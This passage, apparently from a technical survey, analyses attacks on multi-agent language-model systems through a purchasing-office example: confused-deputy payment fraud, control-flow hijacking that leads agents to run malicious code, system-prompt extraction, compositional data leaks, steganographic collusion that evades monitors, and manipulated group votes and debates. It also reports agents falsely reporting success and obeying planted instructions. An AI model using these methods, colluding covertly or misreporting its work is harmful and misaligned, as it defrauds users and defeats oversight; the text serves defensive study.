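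False rejections add up over a series of messages. An ordinary invoice in the purchasing office takes about eight messages, a request to each of four agents and a reply from each. If the receiving agent wrongly rejects 5 per cent of legitimate messages, the chance that all eight get through is 0.95^8, or 66 per cent. About a third of legitimate invoices would then need a second attempt or a clerk's help. To get 95 per cent of them through on the first attempt, the office would need a false rejection rate of about 0.6 per cent per message.

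A test that counts only blocked attacks would not reveal this drawback. Before adopting a defence, the office should also run a batch of ordinary invoices with and without it, and record how many the agents finish, how long the batch takes and how often a clerk has to step in.

The office can also reserve its strictest checks for the most important messages. Yang and colleagues describe a method, MESA, that ranks the links in a system by their importance to security, though they caution that such rankings may not carry over to other tasks, models or topologies. In the office, the most important message is fairly clearly the request for payment. If the office applies the check with the 5 per cent error rate only to that request, 95 per cent of honest invoices will pass without interruption, and a fraudulent request will still be checked before any money is paid.

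## Misused authority and leaked data across agents

Even the strictest check on the payment request needs a rule for what would make the request wrong. In the 3,000-euro invoice theft, the orchestrator is allowed to request a payment, the payments agent is allowed to make it, and the message between them is genuine. The request is wrong because it lets someone with no authority to spend the firm's money use the firm's own authority to do so. Private data can leak in a similar way when several agents each give an answer that their own rules allow, but the answers together reveal what the rules protect.

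Liu and colleagues call the misuse of authority "over-permissive integration" and the escape of data "cross-context leakage." They point out that a language model in these systems is often both the user interface and the program that operates the underlying system. This blurs the line between user and system that ordinary access controls rely on.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 with the example of a compiler that could write to a protected folder because it kept usage statistics there. The folder also held the billing file. A user who wasn't allowed to change that file gave its name as the place to save debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

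The purchasing office has the same weakness. Suppose its payments agent may pay only into accounts on the supplier's record. The fraudster then writes his invoice so that the agent that reads it reports that the recorded account has closed and a new one has replaced it.

| Step | Why the office permits it |
|---|---|
| The fraudster sends an invoice. | Anyone may send one. |
| The reader reports the change of account. | Its job is to report what documents contain. |
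| The orchestrator asks for an update to the supplier's record. | It may request changes to records. |
| The database agent makes the update. | It is the agent that maintains the records. |
| The orchestrator requests payment. | A clerk has asked it to deal with the invoice. |
| The payments agent transfers the money. | The account is on the supplier's record. |

Every step passes a check of whether one agent may request that action from another. The fraudster has permission only to send documents to the office, yet he has changed a record and received a payment. The database agent and the payments agent both acted as his deputies, and neither could have detected this from the request it received.

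### Control-flow hijacking

Control flow is the order in which a system calls its agents. An orchestrator often decides this as it goes, based on what the last agent reported, so that the system can recover from errors. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, exploited this flexibility in three popular frameworks. They distinguish the content an agent returns from its metadata, which includes status reports, error messages and other information about the work's progress. Their attack targets a user who only asks the system to open a web page or file, which contains text that imitates metadata. The agent that opens it passes the text on as its own account of a problem, and the orchestrator tries to solve the problem by calling an agent that can run code.

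The attack arrived through a web page. The hostile code was meant to give an outsider control of the user's computer, but the researchers altered the systems to record when the code would have run instead of running it. They tested two wordings of the user's request with three styles of false error and ran each combination ten times, so each percentage below should cover about 60 runs.

| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Mean |
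|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One orchestrator | 58 | 88 | 88 | 33 | 67 |
| AutoGen, Selector orchestrator | 65 | 98 | 78 | 38 | 70 |
| AutoGen, agents in fixed order | 73 | 100 | 73 | 60 | 77 |
| Crew AI | 62 | 43 | not tested | not tested | 53 |
| MetaGPT | 90 | 88 | 14 | 2 | 49 |

The paper gives averages of 45 to 64 per cent. These can't all be right, because its 58 per cent average for AutoGen with a fixed order is below the rate for any of the four models. The AutoGen means in the table, calculated from the models' rates, match the paper's averages for an attack from a local file, so the paper has probably swapped two columns. If so, the web attack worked rather more often than the paper's headline averages indicate.

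Safety training in the individual models did not prevent this. When a user directly asked for the malicious code, GPT-4o refused 72 per cent of the time and never ran it. In the hijacked teams, it ran the code in 58 to 90 per cent of runs. In one run, the coding agent refused to write anything harmful, so the agent that reads files wrote its own version with a warning not to execute it. A third agent then executed it. In several other runs, the coding agent recognised the danger and put warnings in the code, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to run the code.

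Data theft was harder, probably because it took more steps. It was tested only on Crew AI, where between 3 and 65 per cent of attempts succeeded, depending on the models and on whether the attack came from a file or a web page.

Triedman and colleagues treat control-flow hijacking as distinct from indirect prompt injection, partly because three known injection templates succeeded in at most 1 per cent of runs on the same systems. This shows that the new attack succeeds more often than three old ones, but not that the agents could resist injection, because the templates were fixed and Nasr and colleagues later showed that a defence's success against fixed injections reveals little. Triedman and colleagues also did not test a single agent with all the tools, so it is unclear whether dividing the work made the systems less safe. The code execution is an inter-LLM threat because cutting the link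 between agents would presumably stop most of these attacks, since an agent that can only read files cannot run them.

The models in these tests date from 2024, but a single run in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) shows a similar path with a newer model, MiniMax-M2.5. A user asked for a memory file to be restored from a backup. The backup contained an instruction to delete another file and described the deletion as routine cleanup. One subagent read the backup and changed nothing. The orchestrator then gave the backup's contents to a second subagent, which wrote them to memory, read them back and deleted the file. The user had not yet asked for any cleanup. The test had assigned the attacker's goal to one of the subagents, apparently the second, so its obedience is unsurprising. But the orchestrator gave it both the instruction and the opportunity to act on it while carrying out a legitimate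 request, and nothing checked the instruction on the way.

### Why a model should not enforce permissions

One possible defence is to tell each agent the rules and have it refuse requests that break them. *OrgAccess* (Sanyal, Maharana and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models apply such rules, using 40 types of permission common in organisations. Easy cases involved one permission, medium cases three and hard cases five, some of which conflicted. On the hard cases, GPT-4.1 had an F1 score of 0.27.

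F1 combines precision (*P*), the share of a model's positive answers that are correct, with recall (*R*), the share of true positives that it finds:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

A score of 0.27 is very poor for a model that would guard a firm's money. The score does not measure accuracy, so it does not mean that the model was right 27 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1 dates from early 2025, and newer models may well do better.

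*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using a model to guard a database. In the one-step design, the model received a question, the user's role and the rules, and either wrote a database query or refused. In the two-step design, the model wrote the query and a separate model call checked it against the rules. The study used two collections of databases, Spider and the more business-like BIRD. Its recall figures imply that the following percentages of forbidden requests got through when the models had no worked examples.

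| Model | Spider, one step | Spider, two steps | BIRD, one step | BIRD, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.2 | 13.8 | 23.8 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 8.1 | 13.2 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 12.4 | 17.0 | 7.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 43.9 | 15.8 | 38.7 | 13.1 |

A separate check usually helped a lot, though it made DeepSeek-R1 worse on Spider. It also refused permitted requests, which made up about 23 per cent of the two-step refusals on BIRD. Longer and more complex rules made every design less reliable.

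To mark these answers, Klisura and colleagues used an ordinary program to identify forbidden requests. It compared the tables and columns each query used with those open to the role. The best arrangement is therefore to have the model write the query and similar software check permissions before the query runs. A model trained to check permissions is a poor substitute. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025), a small classifier trained to check roles was right 89.7 per cent of the time but still granted 18.3 per cent of the requests it should have denied.

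Those studies used honest requests. A fraudster would also supply reasons, and *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) found that some models accept weak ones. It asked six models to decide which data an app should have. In six sensitive cases, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 denied access every time, while Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 granted it in three because the justifications sounded plausible. Six cases are too few to rank the models, but the weakness is still serious because a confused deputy is by definition a program that has received a plausible request.

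Some evidence supports giving models a smaller part in these decisions. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), a fixed ceiling ruled out some permissions and a model chose which of the rest each task needed. The model agreed with human labels on 97.1 per cent of 688 decisions. A review found that half of the 20 disagreements were human mistakes, which raised agreement to 98.8 per cent. In the remaining errors, the model withheld permissions that the task needed. These results measure agreement on synthetic tasks, not resistance to an attacker who wants broader permissions. But if the model can only narrow what the ceiling allows, an attacker who deceives it cannot gain permissions beyond that ceiling.

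### Scopes, tokens and delegation records

In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) reviewed defences across many kinds of agent and similarly concluded that a system's structure should keep its parts separate, because prompt instructions cannot be relied on to do so. For permissions, this means putting the limits in the software that carries out an agent's actions.

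A permission scope lists the actions an agent can take, what it can act on, and the limits that apply. The payments agent's scope might be one transfer per order, for no more than the order's value, to an account the firm has had on record for at least a week. The database agent might be allowed to read any supplier's record and correct its telephone number, while only staff can change its bank account. Either scope would have stopped the six-step theft, regardless of how the agents assessed the invoice.

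Scopes that never change tend to be too broad, because they have to cover everything an agent may ever need. An access token is a digital record that allows its holder to perform a particular action for a limited time. The orchestrator could receive one that allows a single payment of up to 840 euros for one order in the next ten minutes. An attacker who steals it an hour later can't use it. But expiry doesn't protect against misuse while the token is valid, and the fraudster doesn't need to steal a token, since the orchestrator will use its own for him.

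Delegation records deal with this by keeping a request's history attached to it. According to Yang and colleagues, authority is misused between agents mainly because its origin, purpose or scope is lost as requests are passed on. For the fraudster's original attack, in which the orchestrator forwards the new account number directly, the record might look like this.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Who started the task | A clerk, at 10:02 |
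| Purpose | Pay the invoice for order 5512 |
| Action allowed | One transfer of up to 3,000 euros |
| Expires | 10:30 |
| Source of the amount | The firm's own order record |
| Source of the account number | A document from outside the firm |

Software can use the first four fields to calculate what the whole chain of agents may do. If *P*(*x*) is the set of actions that *x* may perform or request, the chain's authority is

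*P*(clerk) ∩ *P*(orchestrator) ∩ *P*(payments agent),

the actions that all of them have in common. This removes the deputy's extra privileges. It would have protected Hardy's billing file, because the user who named the file had no right to write to it. It would also stop the database agent from changing a bank account at the request of a clerk who could not change it herself.

It would not stop a direct payment to the fraudster, because the clerk has the right to have invoices paid. The provenance label in the last row of the record lets the payments software refuse an account number that comes only from outside the firm.

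Yang and colleagues describe two early designs for such records. Agentic JWT ties each authorisation to the user's intent and the current step of the work, and SentinelAgent checks intent along a chain of delegations. Purpose is the hardest part to enforce. Software can check that a transfer belongs to a task labelled "pay invoice", but deciding whether an unusual action serves a purpose stated in ordinary language takes judgement. Giving that decision to a model reintroduces the errors described above.

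### Two permitted answers that identify a person

Suppose the purchasing office also buys furniture for staff. The database agent is allowed to report spending by site and budget but not to name anyone. The reader agent is allowed to answer questions about deliveries, including the names on delivery notes, but has no access to budget data. A curious colleague asks the database agent what the medical budget paid for at the Ghent site in March, and learns that it bought one chair. He then asks the reader agent who received chairs at Ghent that month, and learns that the only one went to Anna Peeters.

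Forty people work at Ghent. The first answer shows that one of them has a medical need for a special chair. The second contains no health information, but the colleague can combine the two to work out that this person is Anna Peeters.

*Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong et al., 2025) gives an example in which an outside contractor questions two of a company's agents. The payroll agent reveals the highest salary in a department, and the personnel agent reveals who earns it. The company's policy forbids revealing an individual's exact salary but allows statistics, and the highest salary looks like a statistic even though it is also one person's salary.

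Allowing only averages would not solve the problem. Suppose the payroll agent reports an average of 60,000 euros for ten people in April and 58,000 for nine in June, and the personnel agent confirms that one named employee left in May. If nobody else's pay changed, that employee earned

10 × 60,000 − 9 × 58,000 = 78,000 euros.

Ko and colleagues explain why ordinary protections miss such leaks. Role-based access control, which grants permissions according to a person's job, can hide the salary table but not the answers from which someone could reconstruct it. A filter that checks one exchange at a time lets each part through because each is harmless on its own. Blocking access to either agent would prevent the leak, so it is an inter-LLM threat. Merging the agents would leave the information available, but a filter on the merged agent could at least check both questions together.

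*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) studies this problem as compositional privacy, using hostile and harmless scenarios, and proposes two defences. In the first, each agent considers what the person asking may be trying to work out. In the second, the agents discuss a suspicious question and vote on whether to block it. The reader at the purchasing office would struggle to apply the first defence, because a question about chair deliveries is suspicious only to someone who knows about the question on the medical budget. Agents can share that knowledge in a discussion, but they then learn about sensitive questions put to others. Either defence can block a harmless question, such as one from a warehouse clerk looking for a missing chair.

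### Leaks that never reach the final answer

Data can also reach an agent that doesn't need it without appearing in the output the user receives. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured such leaks in teams where a coordinator assigns work to other agents. It identified seven channels through which private data can travel and concentrated on final outputs, messages between agents and shared memory. Messages between agents leaked private data in 68.8 per cent of cases, compared with 27.2 per cent for final outputs.

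They conclude that checking only final outputs misses 41.7 per cent of violations. That figure is almost exactly the difference between the two rates, so it is probably a share of all cases, not of violations. If both rates cover the same cases, leaks occurred in at least 68.8 per cent of all cases and an output check could catch them in at most 27.2 per cent of all cases, so it would miss at least 60 per cent of the cases with a leak.

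The harm from an internal leak depends on which agent receives the data. If the database agent sends the orchestrator a supplier's whole file when the orchestrator requested only an order number, no outsider has seen the file yet. But the data could now leak through the orchestrator's answers to staff, its entries in the case file, or another company's servers if the orchestrator runs on them.

The structure of the system can be a secret too. Each agent's system prompt, the standing instructions from its developer, may describe its rules, its tools and the agents it works with. Someone who learned from the orchestrator's prompt that it polls other agents only about invoices above 5,000 euros could avoid the poll by sending an invoice for 3,000.

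In *Black-Box Red-Teaming of Multi-Agent Systems via Reinforcement Learning*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to extract the prompts of agents that users cannot address directly. Their attacker knows roughly what the target agent does, sends ordinary queries and sees only the final responses. The coordinator may spoil the attack by choosing a different agent or rewording the query. Existing methods designed for single agents did much worse in these systems, so in this case the link between agents protects them.

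Jia and colleagues overcame it by training two models through trial and error, one to write the request and the other to present it so that the coordinator would forward it nearly unchanged. The models had access to the inner workings of practice systems during training, but not to those of the systems they were tested on. Their queries reached the intended agent more than 98 per cent of the time, and close to 80 per cent of the attacks succeeded, even though every agent had instructions not to reveal its prompt. The tests used simulated teams built on open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the success rate against a commercial system could be quite different.

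Yang and colleagues describe research on two related attacks. MASLeak extracts tools and architecture as well as prompts, and CIA infers which agents communicate with each other. They found little controlled evidence on whether an outsider could learn the same things from response times or network traffic. A cautious developer should assume that prompts will become public. The 5,000-euro limit is safer if software enforces it and the rules still work when a fraudster knows the figure.

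### Need-to-know filters, labels and monitors

A need-to-know filter gives each agent only the data its task requires. *Permit* (2026) explains that such rules usually run outside the model, for example by removing documents before the model reads them or blacking out sensitive fields in its output. The *AgentLeak* results show why filtering only the output is a poor choice. The purchasing office could instead filter each message, so that the payments agent received only an amount, an account and an order number. Often an agent doesn't need the data itself. For example, software could compare the bank account on the invoice with the supplier's account on record and send the checker only the result.

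An agent with limited access may lack something it needs. With only those three fields, the payments agent cannot notice that two invoices describe the same delivery. The model in *Dynamic Capability Scoping* wrongly withheld permissions at a rate of 4.4 per cent. If a task needs four permissions and each independently has that chance of being missing, all four will be available with probability 0.956^4, or about 84 per cent, so roughly one task in six would stall or need help. *Permit* notes that rules outside the model become difficult to manage when permissions are detailed and have many levels.

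Information-flow labels attach the restrictions to the data instead of the agent. Each item's label lists the agents that may read it, and anything made from several items can be read only by agents that may read all of them. Suppose the orchestrator, the checker and the database agent may read an order's price, but only the database agent may read the medical reason for the order. Then only the database agent may read a summary that draws on both.

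This is safe, but the set of permitted readers can only shrink. After several summaries, nobody may be allowed to read the result, and work stops until a person or a trusted program approves its release. If approval becomes routine, people will start approving releases without checking them. Labels on individual items also miss the leak about Anna Peeters, since the colleague had permission to receive both answers and combined them himself.

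A reference monitor is software that every access or message must pass through and that no agent can bypass or alter. Yang and colleagues describe Maris, a reference monitor for multi-agent systems that checks messages and tool use against declared rules. Maris protects only the traffic that passes through it, so the purchasing office would have to route access to the case file through it too.

A monitor can also keep a history, which it needs to catch compositional leaks. Once the colleague had the answer about the medical budget, a monitor could block the answer about who received the chair. Ko and colleagues propose using a model that reads the recent conversation of all the agents and tracks people, figures and policies across it, but they did not build or test it. An attacker could wait until the first answer is no longer part of the recent conversation, or get a friend to ask the second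 question. The monitor's record of everyone's sensitive questions would also make it a valuable target.

The main drawback of a monitor for task performance is that someone must declare the permitted traffic in advance. Triedman and colleagues warn that defences against hijacking may block the flexible decisions that make these teams useful. If the database agent goes down, an orchestrator under strict rules may be unable to ask the reader agent for an order number, even though the reader agent has it. Monitors also delay every message. Measurements of these effects are scarce, although CalBench, a benchmark in the review by Yang and colleagues, compares how well agents coordinate under fixed privacy constraints. An office would have to measure the effects on its own invoices.

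### Lost labels and authority that survives revocation

A label can disappear when a model rewrites the data. Conventional software can follow a marked value through each calculation, but Ko and colleagues explain that a language model mixes all its inputs at every layer, so no part of the output carries a mark showing where it came from. They suggest training agents to leave a faint statistical signature in their choice of words, which a decoder could later detect. The signature would have to survive rephrasing by other agents, which they present as an open problem. Until someone solves it, the only safe option is to accept the shrinking sets of readers.

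Revocation, the withdrawal of authority already given, has a similar weakness. Suppose the office discovers an attack and revokes the orchestrator's token. If the orchestrator has already passed its authority to the payments agent in a new token, that token may continue to work. If each token lasts an hour and each agent issues a new one just before its own expires, a chain of four tokens could last almost four hours. Two rules prevent this: a new token must expire no later than the one it came from, and the software must check at each use that no earlier token in the chain has been revoked. The second rule depends on a central list of revoked tokens. When the list is unreachable, the office has to choose between stopping all payments and allowing some that it has tried to forbid.

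Even with both rules, staff would have to undo what the attacker had already done, because the bank will make a transfer scheduled for midnight without checking any token. Yang and colleagues list among the open problems how to withdraw authority that has already spread and how to keep its scope and origin intact when agents rewrite the request. Until better tools exist, the software should log every action each token authorises, so staff know what to cancel or correct.

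## Manipulated group decisions

The purchasing office decides whether to pay invoices above 5,000 euros by a majority vote of the reader, the database agent and the checker. An attacker can corrupt that decision even if every message is genuine and no agent exceeds its permissions, because each voter is allowed to vote either way. Liu and colleagues call this consensus manipulation and classify it as an inter-LLM threat.

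### Seven voters instead of one checker

Suppose the office replaces its checker with seven voters, each of which judges 80 per cent of invoices correctly. If they make their mistakes independently, the probability that a majority is right is the sum, for *k* from 4 to 7, of

C(7, *k*) × 0.8^*k* × 0.2^(7 − *k*),

where C(7, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of seven. This comes to 96.7 per cent, so the vote removes about five in six of the errors that a single checker would make.

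The table shows what happens if some of the seven voters always vote for the wrong answer. It also covers a stricter rule, under which a clerk decides if fewer than five voters agree.

| Voters who are always wrong | Majority is right (%) | Five agree and are right (%) | Five agree and are wrong (%) | Clerk decides (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.7 | 85.2 | 0.5 | 14.3 |
| 1 | 90.1 | 65.5 | 1.7 | 32.8 |
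| 2 | 73.7 | 32.8 | 5.8 | 61.4 |
| 3 | 41.0 | 0 | 18.1 | 81.9 |

With two dishonest voters, the majority vote is already less reliable than the single checker it replaced. The stricter rule makes far fewer wrong decisions, but only because it makes fewer decisions overall. With three dishonest voters, it never decides correctly and leaves 82 per cent of invoices to the clerk, which would suit an attacker who only wants to delay payments.

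### Votes that are not independent

If all seven voters make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80 per cent of the time, the same as a single voter, so a unanimous vote is no better evidence than one voter's opinion.

Real groups probably fall in between. Suppose one invoice in ten is a forgery that deceives every voter, and the voters err independently on the rest. Each voter can still be right 80 per cent of the time overall, but the majority is now right only 89.6 per cent of the time. Adding more voters could not raise that above 90 per cent.

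Yang and colleagues call this problem loss of independence. A shared model, prompt, search tool or poisoned source can cause it without any voter being dishonest. Voters can also cause it deliberately by colluding in secret. Yang and colleagues cite two studies, *Secret Collusion* and CoMet, as showing that agents can coordinate through hidden channels. One technique is steganography, which hides a message inside harmless text, for example in the choice between synonyms. A monitor that checks the apparent meaning of each message would find nothing wrong.

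The office could look for coordination in the voting record instead. Two independent voters who are each wrong on 20 per cent of invoices should both be wrong on about 4 per cent, or 8 out of 200 audited by a clerk. Twenty shared mistakes would be very unlikely by chance. But two honest voters running on the same model might produce the same pattern, and Yang and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell this apart from collusion. Colluders who vote honestly on everything except one large invoice would leave almost no trace in the record.

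### Byzantine agents and the one-third limit

A Byzantine agent is a member of a group that may behave arbitrarily, for example by lying or telling different members different things. Byzantine fault tolerance is the ability of the honest members to reach agreement anyway. If there are *n* members, all able to communicate directly, and up to *f* of them are Byzantine, a procedure that guarantees agreement exists only if

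*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

A member can safely wait for only *n* − *f* replies, because the Byzantine members may stay silent. But the missing replies may instead be from honest members who are slow, so up to *f* of the replies it receives could be false. That leaves at least *n* − 2*f* honest replies, which are sure to outnumber the false ones only if *n* is greater than 3*f*.

Four members can therefore tolerate one Byzantine agent and seven can tolerate two, but the office's three current voters can't tolerate any. Signatures can relax the limit in some settings, because a member that signs two conflicting statements leaves proof that it lied.

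The condition ensures only that the honest members agree, and they may agree on something false. "Honest" here means only that a member follows the procedure. Two dishonest voters out of seven are within the limit, yet the majority in the table was right only 73.7 per cent of the time. If the other five accept a forged order record as real, a Byzantine procedure that works perfectly will still ensure that all five agree to pay the fraudster.

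The limit also matters less when one trusted program collects the votes. Every member then gets the same result, so dishonest voters gain nothing by telling different members different things and have to win an ordinary count. In the office, however, the orchestrator counts the votes. An attacker who controls it can report a false result, poll only the agents likely to agree, or show the voters a misleading summary. Liu and colleagues also warn that a compromised coordinator can suppress good alternatives and misinform selected agents.

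The payments software could count the votes itself and accept only signed votes that identify the invoice. This would prevent a false count but not a misleading summary, so the voters would also need to open the invoice and the order themselves.

The network's topology also limits how many Byzantine agents a group can tolerate. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) cites a classical result that this number, *f*, must be less than half the network's connectivity, which is the smallest number of agents whose removal would split the network. Removing one agent can split a chain or a star, and removing two can split a ring, so none of these networks can guarantee agreement with even one Byzantine agent, however many honest agents they have.

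### Whether language models reach agreement at all

Even when the classical condition guarantees that a suitable procedure exists, language models instructed to cooperate may not follow one. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested whether they do in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, using groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents. Each agent started with a random number from 0 to 50, and all had to settle on one of the starting numbers within 50 rounds. The agents had no preference for any number and could read one another's proposals and reasons. A run ended early if two thirds voted to stop.

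Without any attacker, only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The rate was 67.4 per cent for Qwen3-14B and 15.8 per cent for the smaller Qwen3-8B. The overall rate fell from 46.6 per cent in groups of four to 33.3 per cent in groups of sixteen. Warning the agents that some members might be malicious, when none were, lowered Qwen3-14B's rate from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones. Agreement became rarer still, but when the group failed, it almost always ran out of time rather than agreeing on an invalid number. These attackers had to send every member the same message, so a real attacker would have more options. In the purchasing office, this kind of attack would keep the voters from reaching a decision on large invoices.

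Anand and Pappas ran a similar game with 15 honest agents on Llama 3.2 3B, an even smaller model. Their Byzantine agents pulled some proposals up and others down to stop the honest agents from agreeing. Under the classical condition, a group with 15 honest agents can tolerate up to seven Byzantine ones, but agreement often failed with far fewer. At the most random setting they tried, all ten runs with two Byzantine agents failed, as did all ten runs with four.

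Ordinary software fixed most of this by removing the *f* lowest and *f* highest proposals before the agents saw them. The defender does not need to know the exact number of attackers. In one test, the software always removed six proposals from each end, and the group agreed in every run.

| Actual Byzantine agents | Agreement without the filter (%) | Agreement with the filter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 100 |
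| 2 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 20 | 100 |

Each figure comes from only ten runs, and elsewhere the paper reports 10 per cent for what appears to be the same unfiltered setting with two attackers. Even so, the filter's benefit is too large and consistent to be due to chance.

However, the attack was nearly ideal for the filter because the Byzantine agents proposed extreme numbers. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker could evade it with values inside the honest range. For example, if honest readings of a blurred invoice run from 840 to 890 euros, a dishonest reader can report 890 every time. The filter is also useless for a yes-or-no vote, because removing equal numbers of votes from both ends doesn't change the majority.

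Both studies used small open models, and much stronger models may agree more easily. The results still suggest that software should determine when a group has reached a decision, rather than the agents' own negotiation.

### Persuasion in debate

A dishonest agent can do more damage by changing other agents' votes than by casting its own. In multi-agent debate as described in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), agents answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own over several rounds and then vote. *Debate to Deceive* (2026) cites research in which debate made answers more accurate. In one study, more persuasive debaters led to more truthful answers, but a dishonest agent can also be persuasive.

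*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (2024) tested groups of three agents over three rounds, with one agent trying to convince the other two of a wrong answer. Accuracy fell with every model, and least with GPT-4o. Accuracy can fall without any persuasion, because one agent's wrong vote makes a correct majority less likely. If three independent voters are each right 80 per cent of the time, the majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time, but this drops to 64 per cent if one of them is always wrong. The results from each round are better evidence of persuasion. With every model except GPT-4o, accuracy fell steadily as the debate went on, while agreement with the dishonest agent rose.

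Suppose one dishonest member of the group of seven makes arguments that reduce the accuracy of the other six from 80 to 70 per cent. The majority is then right 74.4 per cent of the time, almost the same as with two dishonest members who persuade nobody. The office could prevent this persuasion by collecting votes before the members see one another's answers, but honest members could then no longer correct each other.

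A group's structure also affects how well it corrects mistakes. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) made agents faulty either by rewriting their roles or by inserting errors into their messages. Performance fell by 5.5 per cent in hierarchies, 10.5 per cent in flat groups and 23.7 per cent in chains. The paper attributes the smaller drop in hierarchies to the top agent, which receives several versions of the answer and can reject a bad one. This advantage would disappear if the top agent were the faulty one.

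With GPT-3.5, inserting errors did slightly more harm than rewriting agents' roles, apparently because agents with rewritten roles gradually stopped following them and began correcting errors when other agents asked. Newer models are better at keeping to a role, so tests on older models may understate the harm a dishonest agent can do.

### True statements that support a false conclusion

An attacker can mislead a group using only true statements. Suppose the seven voters must decide whether to pay a supplier in advance, which depends on whether it will soon go bankrupt. Of ten relevant facts, five each double the odds of bankruptcy and five each halve them, so together they leave the odds at one to one. A rival sends the office only the first five, which raise the odds to 2^5, or 32 to one. A voter who takes these facts as a fair sample will put the probability of bankruptcy at 97 per cent,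 when all ten facts would put it at 50 per cent.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of deception in *Lying with Truths*. They used Twitter posts about six news events, including the 2014 Sydney café siege. One agent drafted a story from posts marked as true or uncontroversial, another divided it into short posts and chose their order, and a third checked the facts and asked for more convincing versions. The resulting posts never stated the target claim, a false or unverified rumour. In the Sydney case, posts about hostages appeared near a count of 13 people, and the agents reading them concluded there were 13 hostages.

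Five separate analyst agents read each feed and judged whether it supported the claim. On average, they accepted the claim 74.4 per cent of the time with the eight commercial models tested and 70.6 per cent with the six open ones. Claude 3 Haiku was misled most often, at 91.5 per cent, and Claude 4.5 Haiku least often, at 42.4 per cent. Asking two open models to reason step by step raised their acceptance rates by 3 to 5 percentage points, perhaps because it gave them more chances to invent connections.

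On one event, the full team of attackers succeeded 77.0 per cent of the time, compared with 26.8 per cent for a single agent with one set of instructions. Attacks worked best with 11 to 15 posts, and longer feeds tended to include contradictions.

These rates may overstate the problem, since some unverified rumours could be true and some feeds came close to stating them. One claim was that the gunman in an Ottawa shooting had converted to Islam, and the draft for that feed mentioned reports of a conversion. A follow-up by much of the same team, *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), suggests that such feeds are uncommon. A classifier found a post that directly supported the claim in only 6.3 per cent of 158 attack feeds, but it ran on GPT-4.1-mini, the same model that had written the feeds.

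The follow-up, which covered 1,090 claims, also tested whether a group would correct its members. A majority of the five analysts still accepted 59.6 to 75.0 per cent of the claims, depending on the model family. A judge that read the feed and all five reports accepted 57.7 to 69.5 per cent.

Five independent analysts would have done even worse. If each accepts a false claim 70 per cent of the time, a majority of the five accepts it 84 per cent of the time, because voting helps only when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. The observed rates were mostly lower, which suggests that the analysts tended to be right or wrong together. They had all read the same feed, so their agreement added little evidence.

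Removing one suspicious post would not solve this. When Hu and colleagues removed the post that most increased belief in the claim, the verdict changed in only 15.5 per cent of feeds, compared with 4.8 per cent when they removed a random post. They propose a monitor that checks how each post relates to the claim and flags a feed if it strongly promotes the claim but no post would establish it. The monitor flagged 91.1 per cent of attack feeds and 4.4 per cent of ordinary ones. Giving its assessment to four models made their decisions 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points more accurate.

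The monitor assumes that a single post can prove any true claim. When the researchers used the same attack method to promote claims that were not rumours, only 38.8 per cent of the feeds contained such a post, so the monitor could wrongly flag up to 61 per cent of them. It would also fail to recognise a valid conclusion that depends on two documents, such as an invoice and the matching order. A more practical safeguard for the office is for ordinary software to give every voter the supplier's full record, so that no outsider chooses the evidence.

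### Weighted votes and reputations

Equal votes waste information if some voters are more reliable than others. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models*, propose WBFT, which gives each model a voting weight of

*W* = α*A* + β*B*, with α + β = 1.

*A* is the model's share of the group's total score for answer quality, and *B* is its share of the total score for trustworthiness. One model, the leader, proposes an answer, and each of the others votes for it unless it rates its own answer higher. The answer is accepted if models with more than two thirds of the total weight vote for it and it then passes a similar confirmation round.

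Fifteen volunteers rated the system's answers 20.5 per cent higher than a single model's and 8.8 per cent higher than those of a group without WBFT. In a test on 20 written descriptions of road accidents, the system's instructions scored 92.25 out of 100, while four models working alone averaged 86 to 88. These results are reasonable evidence that weighted voting can choose better answers, but the accident test apparently included no malicious model.

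The evidence on security is weaker. Luo and colleagues drew the trust scores from assumed distributions instead of measuring trustworthiness. They measured security by how often the group approved the leader's answer, which again captures agreement and not whether the answer was true. They report that more unequal trust scores make approval more likely, but their formula gives the opposite result whenever each voter has more than a two-thirds chance of approving.

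Their proof of fault tolerance also has a gap. It assumes that fewer than a third of the members are Byzantine and treats them as having less than a third of the weight, but two members out of seven could hold half the weight if their scores were high enough. The leader also assigns the weights, so a dishonest leader could favour its accomplices unless the others can check its figures.

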